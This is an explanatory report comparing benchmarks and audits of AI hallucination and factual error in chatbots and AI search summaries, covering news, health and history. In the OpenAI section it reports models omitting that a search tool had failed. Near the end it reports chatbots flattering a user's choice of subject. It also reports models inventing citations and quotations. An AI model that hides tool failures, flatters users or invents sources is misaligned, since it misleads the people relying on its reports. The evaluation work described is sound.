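| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Index | Share of answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 | 44% |
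| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 48% | 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79 | 12 | about 57% | 67 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 45 to 66 | 1 to 2 | 4.2% | 43 to 64 | 95 to 98% |

The hallucination rate is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest rate of the four 2025 models in the table, yet the answers it gave were correct no more often than GPT-5's. It abstained often and gave far fewer correct answers overall. The third-lowest rate in the current ranking, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that most likely declined to answer nearly every question.

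A high hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is badly calibrated either. A model could be 87% sure of each of its answers to 100 questions and get 87 of them right. Its confidence would match its accuracy, and it would score best on the index by answering every question. But because it never abstains, all 13 of its failures would be wrong answers, and its hallucination rate would be 100%. The last column of the table is more useful to a reader who has an answer in front of them.

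### What changed between 2025 and 2026

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above zero, out of 36 models. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, a program that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

A year later the top score was 67. Between the two scores, in October 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1, which removed the questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on the new version, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

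A high score could also mean that developers had trained their models on the test. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the original questions and kept the rest private, so scores on the two sets can be compared. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. This gives little sign of training on the published questions, which would have raised the public scores.

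Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best score rose from 36 to 79 right answers per hundred questions, and wrong answers fell from 31 to 12. The hallucination rate rose slightly over the same period. Fable makes fewer errors because it can answer more questions correctly, but it is no more likely to abstain when it can't.

Google's models changed mainly in how readily they abstain. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate more than three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, which puts it near 80% or above. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4.2%. A change that large suggests that developers can control how readily a model abstains, and that they disagree about how much abstention users want. The experiments with three-way rewards also found such control in small models.

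Neither size nor general ability guaranteed a good score in 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, beat several models that did better on tests of reasoning and coding, because it guessed less. The best model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### Conversations with citations

People often use chatbots for longer explanations and follow-up questions, which are harder to grade than a single short answer. HalluHard tests this kind of conversation with 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and programming. After each reply, another language model generates the user's next question. Outside programming, a checking system picks out five claims per reply and looks up the source cited for each, using the full text where possible. A claim fails if the source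 doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

In one case, a model cited the SimpleQA paper with the correct details but wrote that the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge. In fact, the paper requires that the benchmark's answers not change over time. A reader who checked only that the paper existed would have missed the error.

The table gives the failure rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. The programming rates are the share of replies that contain at least one invented package, import or function.

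| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The benchmark measures whether a reader can verify an answer from its citations. This matters for anyone who reuses the references, but it is a stricter test than whether the answer is true. A true statement fails if the model attributes it to the wrong guideline, and a model without web access has to recall both the fact and its source. These rates therefore do not mean that 86% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about medicine was false.

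Search helped most with research and medicine. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law, and Claude did slightly worse with it in programming. Search also changed the typical error from inventing a source to misreporting one. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but the cited source still did not support 29.5% of claims. For GPT-5.2, that figure was 51.6%.

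Fan and colleagues think file formats are a large part of the cause of this. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from a link, so the models probably described papers they had not read in full. Claude cited more encyclopedias and GPT-5.2 more research papers, which would explain why Claude's claims held up better. If they are right, better tools for reading documents should remove many of these errors.

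In the three subjects with citations, failure rates rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first reply appeared again later, because its earlier text becomes part of the prompt. In programming, failure rates fell as users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

Reasoning before answering generally reduced failures, but more reasoning did not always help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46.4% of claims with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. Longer reasoning tends to produce longer replies with more references, so there are more claims that could be wrong.

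Small differences between models mean little here, because the checking system makes errors. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling some 120 claims from the research questions. In 88% of cases, the system agreed with them on whether the source supported the claim, and they agreed with each other in 92.5%. Nobody made the same comparison for law or medicine. The models have also had several successors since the results came out in February 2026.

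The same researchers ran a smaller experiment on when models abstain. They asked short questions about real but little-known artworks and papers, and about ones they had made up. Models invented answers more often for the real items and abstained more often on the made-up ones. This resembles the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku that partly recognizing a name was enough to switch off the default refusal.

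Dasu and colleagues found nearly the reverse with made-up software packages, which most models accepted as real. This may be because a request for help with a package implies that the package exists, while a direct question about a painting makes its existence the obvious thing to check.

### OpenAI's figures on factual errors

OpenAI also tests its models on conversations in which ChatGPT users reported a factual error. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports how often the new model makes any factual error in these conversations and how often it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported errors. The gains were largest when the model had little time to reason. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also improved on their predecessors.

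OpenAI warns that the absolute rates on this test are much higher than in normal use, because it selects conversations that are especially prone to error. The selection also affects comparisons between models. If two models are equally reliable but make different errors, the second will look better on a set of questions that the first got wrong. This could explain part of Astra's advantage if some of the reported conversations came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also misses errors that users never noticed, which are the ones most likely to spread.

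In May, The Verge (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on questions about subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had reported. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reported results on financial, medical and legal questions. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, replies with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna.

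Multiplying these reductions together would be wrong, because the May figures count claims and the August figures count whole replies. A percentage reduction also doesn't show the rate itself, since a fall of 68% could take it from 30% to about 10%, or from 3% to about 1%.

Counting the replies that contain any error favours short replies. If, for illustration, each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, a reply with 20 claims has a 46% chance of containing an error, compared with 26% for a reply with ten. OpenAI designed the August update partly to make replies more focused, so some of the improvement may come from replies making fewer claims. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since in this example a reply would have to shrink from 20 claims to about five to produce a 68% reduction.

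Shorter replies may also explain some of the improvement in some GPT-6 models. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations, GPT-6 Sol's replies were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's. Astra's replies were almost exactly as long as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Astra's improvement is probably not an effect of length.

Another OpenAI test gives a model a task that would normally require a search, but with a broken search tool, and counts how often the final reply fails to mention that the tool didn't work. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this about ten times as often as Astra. Kalai and colleagues had identified failed retrieval as a case where right-or-wrong grading still encourages invention, so the improvement is directly relevant to their argument, although OpenAI does not attribute it to a change in grading.

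### Benchmark questions and ordinary questions

All of these tests select for difficulty. AA-Omniscience uses questions that only an expert could answer, HalluHard concentrates on specialised sources, and OpenAI's reported conversations had already gone wrong once. Error rates on ordinary questions should be much lower. But the tests also leave out some things that make ordinary questions hard. AA-Omniscience excludes ambiguous questions, and fewer than 2% of its questions concern facts that first became available in 2025, the year it was published. People ask vague questions, questions with false assumptions, and questions about this week's news, which auditors test separately.

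OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT traffic come closest to ordinary use. With web search available, 4.8% of replies from GPT-5's reasoning version contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 22.0% for o3, an earlier reasoning model. The rate was 11.6% for the faster version of GPT-5 and 20.6% for GPT-4o, an older model. These figures are better evidence of progress than a percentage reduction alone, because they include the error rates themselves. However, outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have no access to the conversations.

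Even a low error rate can produce many false answers. OpenAI said in August 2026 that a billion people use ChatGPT every week. If each asked one factual question a week and 1% of the replies contained a major error, ten million people would receive such a reply each week.

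## Audits of chatbots and AI search summaries on news and health

Outsiders can't see the conversations behind OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, so they audit public products by asking their own questions and grading the answers. Audits on news and health report failure rates from about 7% to 50%, and results for the same product can differ widely between audits. In 2025, Gemini came last of four assistants in one audit of news answers and second of ten in another.

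### News answers graded by journalists

One of the largest audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each came with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists at the broadcasters rated 2,709 replies for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion.

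The audit found at least one significant issue in 45% of the replies. The most common problem was sourcing (31%), which includes giving no source or citing a page that does not support the claim. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of replies, although the 45% figure is often quoted as an error rate. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its replies, mostly because 72% had sourcing problems, compared with 15% to 24% for the other assistants. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

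Many of the factual errors came from outdated information. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope in answers to a broadcaster, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot's answer also gave the date of Francis's death. Such errors don't quite fit any of the three kinds of false answer, because the source may have been right when it was written.

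Of the 1,053 replies that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity misreported a quotation from the union leader Sharon Graham. It quoted her as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article it cited, she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts". The reply also included two quotations that the BBC could not find anywhere and that appear to be hallucinations.

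The BBC had run a smaller audit of the same four assistants in December 2024. Among the replies the BBC collected, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 in that round to 37% of 237 in the later one, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The overall fall is larger than chance would normally produce in samples this small, but the fall in accuracy problems may not be. The BBC mostly used paid versions in the first round and free ones in the second, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

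The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with AI assistants for audiences and want regulators to act. However, OpenAI's own data gives some reason to trust the accuracy figure. OpenAI found a major incorrect claim in 20.6% of replies to users from GPT-4o, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT at the time. The two measurements used different questions and graders, so their closeness is partly luck, but the match still makes it less likely that the journalists were unreasonably strict.

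OpenAI reported much lower error rates for the GPT-5 models that followed, so the 2025 audit probably overstates the errors of today's assistants. The EBU was still citing the audit's results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of respondents to the Reuters Institute's international survey used chatbots for news.

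### Chatbots tested with known falsehoods

Most of the EBU's questions contained no false claims. NewsGuard, which rates news sources, instead tests whether chatbots repeat ten false claims that are spreading online. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes the three prompts NewsGuard writes for each claim: one is neutral, one assumes the claim is true, and one imitates a malicious user trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. So each chatbot answers 30 prompts per round. The table shows the results of four rounds. The share of debunks in the two August rounds is calculated from the other figures.

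| Round | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The headline is correct, but debunks also became more common because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Among the prompts they answered, the share of false replies rose much less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate" that counts refusals as failures, which fell from 49% to 35%. If a debunk earns one point and a repeated falsehood loses one, as in the AA-Omniscience index, the score barely changed, from 33 to 30.

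The rate also varies widely from month to month. It rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as it rose over the full year from August 2024 to August 2025. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that July's rate was low because there were fewer fast-moving stories that month. Each round has only ten claims, so two or three difficult ones can change the result considerably. In January 2026 the rate was more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These figures don't establish a clear trend since mid-2025.

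Each chatbot was tested on only 30 prompts, but the differences between them are large enough to matter. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its replies and Gemini in 17%, compared with 47% for Perplexity and 57% for Inflection's chatbot. According to The Decoder, Perplexity had debunked every claim a year earlier. Results also vary by language. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, NewsGuard's Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) audited chatbots in seven languages and found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, although these include refusals.

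In February 2026, the charity Full Fact began testing chatbots on the claims its reporters were checking. Just before publishing an article, the reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT. Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model accepted an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window as real.

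Full Fact did not publish the total number of replies, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors. Each of the 39 is a list entry that can cover up to four models that made the same error. Of the 33 entries from before publication, 27 concern pictures or videos. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had given the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This is a serious objection because a model that can't see a picture can only guess from the words around it, though it could have replied that it couldn't see the picture.

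Google's complaint that the Gemini models were out of date is weaker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Full Fact described as part of Google's most recent generation, appears in nine of the 39 entries. Both companies also objected that Full Fact had used the models through a developer channel instead of the consumer products, which may give different answers.

The most favourable audit is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, from August 2026. NewsGuard gave the American broadcaster 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each narrative, the researchers wrote a neutral question and one that assumed the narrative was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok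 and Claude, all with web access. NPR put them to the search engines Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex.

NPR counted a reply as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. A reply that did none of these was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". The chatbots debunked about three quarters of the narratives. They failed to challenge the narrative in 12 of 180 replies (7%), while the search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results (15%), according to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade article drafted with AI and edited by staff.

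NPR counted a page of search results as a failure only if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood, so a reader could still choose a false link on a page that passed. This lenient standard for search makes the chatbots' better result more impressive. But the comparison covered only 15 narratives, and one of the four search engines, Yandex, is Russian.

The AI summaries above the search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the falsehoods but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and failed on most of those, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

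NPR's headline said that chatbots had done "surprisingly well", while NewsGuard presents its audit results as warnings. The results were similar, with chatbots debunking about three quarters of false claims in the test NPR covered and 75% in NewsGuard's July 2025 round. NPR's result looks better mainly because it compares chatbots with search engines, which also return false information.

### How web search changes the errors

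A chatbot without web access can only decline to answer or make something up when asked about an event after its training. One with web access can also repeat what it finds, but if no reliable page is available, it may repeat a false claim and cite sources for it.

NewsGuard's figures fit this account. Between August 2024 and August 2025, several chatbots gained web search, and the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. When they answered prompts they would previously have declined, they sometimes debunked the falsehood and sometimes repeated it. The companies had also trained their chatbots to be less cautious, so the figures don't show how much of the change came from search and how much from training.

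The HalluHard benchmark is better evidence that search reduces invention, because it tested the same models with and without search. Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer faulty references on research questions when it could search. But models can still invent things when they search, as the made-up quotations about the Birmingham strike show.

An example from NPR's test shows how a chatbot can retrieve a falsehood and repeat it. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to a report in the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine's branding, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. Meta AI said only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

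Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and other researchers found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. According to Abu-Fadel, models rejected 93% of the false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had addressed.

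With these percentages, a chatbot's failure rate can double without any change in the chatbot. If fact-checkers have covered four fifths of the claims in an audit, the expected failure rate is

0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 24% ≈ 10%

and if they have covered only one fifth, it is

0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 24% ≈ 21%

This could explain part of the monthly variation in NewsGuard's results, since fact-checkers need time to respond to a new story. However, fact-checkers choose which claims to address and may prefer prominent ones that reporters have also covered, so the 17-point gap is not necessarily an effect of the fact-checks.

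Full Fact's trial comes closer to isolating that effect, because it asked the same models the same question before and after an article appeared. All the models that had accepted the Ryanair picture corrected their answers afterwards. Grok and one Gemini model also withdrew false claims about other stories and cited Full Fact's articles, which suggests the articles caused the change. But two other Gemini models still described an AI-generated picture of Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission as real. Grok corrected a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then wrongly said he was not the mayor.

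These failures show that a correct page online helps only if the search finds it and the model relies on it over other pages. NewsGuard found in July 2025 that some chatbots gave hoax sites the same weight as authoritative fact-checks and seemed to treat frequent repetition of a claim as a sign of reliability. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed replies than in its successful ones. In September 2026, the press freedom group RSF reported that chatbots were serving content from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026).

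*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, describes an experiment in which Matthew DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict which of six ratings each claim had received, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". From memory, they scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, but Google's models often failed to find useful pages. When the researchers supplied summaries of relevant PolitiFact articles, the best score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

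DeVerna and colleagues conclude that poor access to the right information limits the models more than poor reasoning does. The experiment supports this, but it was an easy test because the summaries came from the same articles as the ratings. It shows that models can use a good fact-check when given one, which isn't possible for a claim that nobody has checked.

### Whether the cited pages support AI summaries

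Google has said that AI Overviews, its AI search summaries, "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model draws on search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested this at Washington University in St. Louis in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 trending searches into Google and collected the 7,583 summaries that appeared. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the text of the pages the summary cited.

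The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims and did not support the other 11.0%, or about one in nine. The unsupported claims were of three kinds:

| Problem | Share of all claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are on sale at AXS, a site that none of the cited pages names |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, when the source describes a flight around it without entering orbit |
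| The cited pages contradict one another | 1.4% | The year in which Dan Levy's film *Good Grief* came out |

Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, including all 60 in the three categories of unsupported claims. But the largest of these categories may include some claims that did have support, because the researchers could not read posts on social media and video sites and left them out. YouTube, Facebook and Instagram alone supplied nearly 13% of the citations. The 4.1% of claims where a source disagreed with the summary or with another source is a more reliable figure.

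As with HalluHard, neither figure measures how often answers are false. The claim about Coachella may be true, and a supported claim is false if the page is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the pages cited in AI summaries came from more credible sites, on average, than the other results on the first page, but that this credibility made little difference to whether the summary reported the pages correctly. Choosing better sources should therefore lead summaries to repeat fewer falsehoods, but may do little to stop them from misreporting what the sources say.

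In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues at Northwestern University found much weaker support for health answers. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, and 96.4% produced an AI summary. A classifier, a model trained to compare statements with sources, classified 47% of the statements it could check as supported by the cited pages. It was stricter than the researchers, who corrected for this and estimated the figure at about 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. When a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, the summary said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages advised.

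About 43% of cited statements lacked support in this study, compared with 11% of claims in the earlier one. Part of the gap comes from differences in the questions. Half of the trending searches were about sport, while half of the health questions were longer than 31 words. The studies also tested support differently. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the summary backed it up, whereas Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that statement. The second test is stricter, and it is the one a reader makes by clicking the link beside a sentence.

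### Health answers compared with medical advice

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against criteria that doctors had written for each question. The summaries earned 54% of the available points for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for missing rather than wrong content. When questions described an emergency, 95% of the summaries told the user to seek care with appropriate urgency.

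The measured rate of outright errors depends on how specific the check is. On a general check for anything factually incorrect, 93% of the summaries passed. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to watch for, and 22% of the summaries for those questions contained one. One such claim was a recommendation to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The grader had missed many of these errors when it applied only the general check.

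Summaries with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and those without citations scored about as well as those with them. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer largely from what it learned in training and find matching citations afterwards, or that the web pages themselves may be out of date or reflect no medical consensus. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, retrieval does less to prevent errors on established medical subjects than on recent news, and the citations don't reliably show where an answer came from.

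The BMJ Open audit, published in April 2026, tested chatbots on subjects where misinformation is already common. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They classed a reply as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They rated 30% of the 250 replies somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

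The replies were confident and carried few caveats. Meta AI refused two questions, and the other chatbots refused none. No chatbot produced a fully accurate reference list. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer. Open-ended questions, which usually asked for a list, produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic replies. Asking for a list may lead a chatbot to include weaker suggestions when the evidence supports only one or two items.

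However, the researchers wrote the questions to "strain" the models towards misinformation or bad advice, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. They also ran the test in February 2025, 14 months before publication, so the April 2026 news stories reporting that half of chatbots' health answers were problematic were based on older models.

An earlier audit, *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), used more ordinary questions. It examined Google's answers to 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. Agnoli and colleagues report that the AI summaries left out basic medical safeguards in the vast majority of cases, which suggests that omissions aren't confined to long or difficult questions.

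### Why the audits disagree

The table lists the main results. The EBU and NPR each appear twice because the same replies have two very different failure rates, depending on what counts as a failure.

| Audit | Date of test | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ Group | February 2025 | Health questions designed to strain the models | A reply that could lead to ineffective treatment or harm | 50% |
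| EBU | May–June 2025 | News questions from audiences | Any significant issue | 45% |
| EBU | May–June 2025 | News questions from audiences | A significant accuracy problem | 20% |
| NewsGuard | August 2025 | False claims, including malicious prompts | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| Xu and colleagues | March–April 2026 | Trending Google searches | A claim that no cited page supports | 11% |
| NPR, chatbots | July 2026 | State falsehoods, half in leading questions | Anything short of a clear debunk | about 25% |
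| NPR, chatbots | July 2026 | State falsehoods, half in leading questions | No challenge to the falsehood | 7% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | September 2026 | Detailed health questions | A cited statement without support | about 43% |

The audits probably also disagree because their questions are worded differently. A leading question requires the chatbot to correct the user before answering, and a malicious prompt asks for the falsehood outright. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts are leading or malicious, whereas Full Fact used only neutral questions. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), which describes an audit of six chatbots on emerging news, also reports "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" and large differences between regions.

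The rate of significant issues varies by subject, even within one audit. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's journalists found significant issues in 48% of replies about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An auditor who used only questions like the second would report a rate about a fifth as high as one who used only questions like the first. Audits of answers about the past use different questions from these.

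As with OpenAI's figures, the result depends on whether an audit counts claims or whole replies. The summaries that Xu and colleagues checked contained about 13 claims each, of which an average of 1.4 were unsupported. If the unsupported claims were scattered at random, 78% of the summaries would contain at least one. Such claims probably cluster in the weaker summaries, which would make the share lower, but a rate of one unsupported claim in nine could still mean that a large share of summaries have problems.

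### What the audits can't show about ordinary use

Google told NPR that the 30 questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use, and that many of the "failed" responses still offered useful context and links. The first objection is fair if someone uses the results to estimate how often Google's users receive false information, but it is weaker against NPR's comparison, which gave the same questions to chatbots and search engines. Rare questions can also matter if people ask them when a false story is spreading.

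To estimate how often ordinary users receive false answers, an auditor would need to know how often people ask each kind of question:

overall failure rate = sum over all kinds of question of (share of use × failure rate)

Suppose that 2% of questions concern a circulating falsehood, and that chatbots fail on 25% of those questions and 3% of all others (these figures are made up, apart from the 25%). The overall failure rate is then about 3.4%. If a war or an election raises the share of questions about such falsehoods to 20%, the overall rate rises to 7.4%. Audits can measure the failure rates, but only the companies know how often people ask each kind of question.

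The trending searches come closest to ordinary use of any in these audits, but they are still a limited sample. They came from one location in the United States, through a browser with no search history, and they leave out the rare and personal searches that never trend. Only 13.7% of them produced an AI summary, compared with 64.7% of those phrased as questions, so how often people see a summary depends on how they search.

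Most audits also grade a single reply, though users can follow up. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. But a user who already believes a falsehood may press the chatbot to agree. Testing whether people believe the false answers they receive requires separate experiments on readers.

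Companies can also fix the answers to the specific questions an auditor reports. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's summaries had failed, Bing stopped showing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Repeating those questions would show an improvement even if Bing handled other false claims no better than before. NewsGuard avoids this problem by choosing new claims for each round, but that makes its rounds harder to compare.

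## Tests of what AI systems say and show about the past

A chatbot can usually find many web pages about a news story, but much of what historians know rests on a single document, which is often not online or is in a language with little text on the web. Such facts raise the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and a document that nobody has scanned never reaches the model. Popular accounts of a few famous events appear in the training text many times. Waddington compares training data to an archive, because people decided what was worth recording and what to digitise. Those decisions left gaps in what a model learns, and its fluent prose gives no sign of them.

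### What replaced a schoolgirl's diary

Sand asked three chatbots about the diary of Setsuko S., who wrote her entry about Saipan on 20 August 1944, more than a month after the battle had ended. She had read a newspaper report about Japanese civilians who killed themselves in the battle's last days. An American magazine writer had reported the deaths sensationally, Japanese newspapers had exaggerated them, and Setsuko dramatised them again for a school assignment. She hoped to be "no weaker than the Japanese women who made the ultimate sacrifice in Saipan". Sand teaches the paragraph because it shows how a young civilian got her information. He tells his students that two years later she was a nanny for an American family in occupied Tokyo, so that they don't take the paragraph as proof of an unbending national character.

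In Gemini's version, Setsuko watched "the horizon fill with American ships" and moved from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment". Gemini turned a reader of propaganda into an eyewitness and replaced her patriotism with feelings a modern reader might find more sympathetic. Sand's question did not mention the battle, and from its wording Setsuko might have lived on the island in peacetime or gone there on honeymoon after the war. Both Gemini and ChatGPT also flattered the user's choice of subject. ChatGPT called the diary, which Setsuko's family had printed privately, "one of the most frequently cited".

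Sand calls AI an "anti-primary source machine" because of this substitution. A primary source is a record made at the time, and it is often valuable because it departs from the familiar story. A model that has never seen the diary produces something close to a typical Saipan diary, so everything particular to Setsuko disappears. Next-token prediction would be expected to have this effect, but the evidence is one question put to three systems, and Sand hesitates to generalise from it. He also suspects that invention is fundamental to how chatbots are designed. DeepSeek's statement that it knew of no verifiable record counts against this, as do the experiments in which a different reward made models abstain far more often.

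### History exams for models

Unlike a single case, an exam can measure how much history a model knows. The best-known exam comes from *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser, Kondor and colleagues, 2024), which turned part of the Seshat Global History Databank into multiple-choice questions. Researchers have been compiling Seshat since 2011 with the help of historians and archaeologists. The test draws on 36,000 data points about some 600 past societies, most of them from between the Neolithic and the Industrial Revolution. Each question names a society, a period and a feature, such as writing. The model must say whether the feature was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent. "Inferred" means that the evidence is only indirect.

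"Present" is the right answer to 47% of the questions, so a model that always chose it would look fairly knowledgeable. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives each of the four answers equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) / 4

Here a₁ is the percentage of questions with the answer "present" that the model gets right, and the other three terms are the equivalent percentages for the other three answers. A model that always chose "present" would score (100 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4 = 25%, the same as one that guessed at random. The team also scored the models on a two-way version, present or absent, where guessing gives 50%. The figures in brackets are the scores rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100.

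| Model | Four-way score | Two-way score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 46.0% (28) | 60.0% (20) |
| GPT-4o | 44.7% (26) | 63.2% (26) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.8% (21) | 62.6% (25) |
| Llama 3 70B | 39.5% (19) | 62.6% (25) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39.0% (19) | 60.2% (21) |
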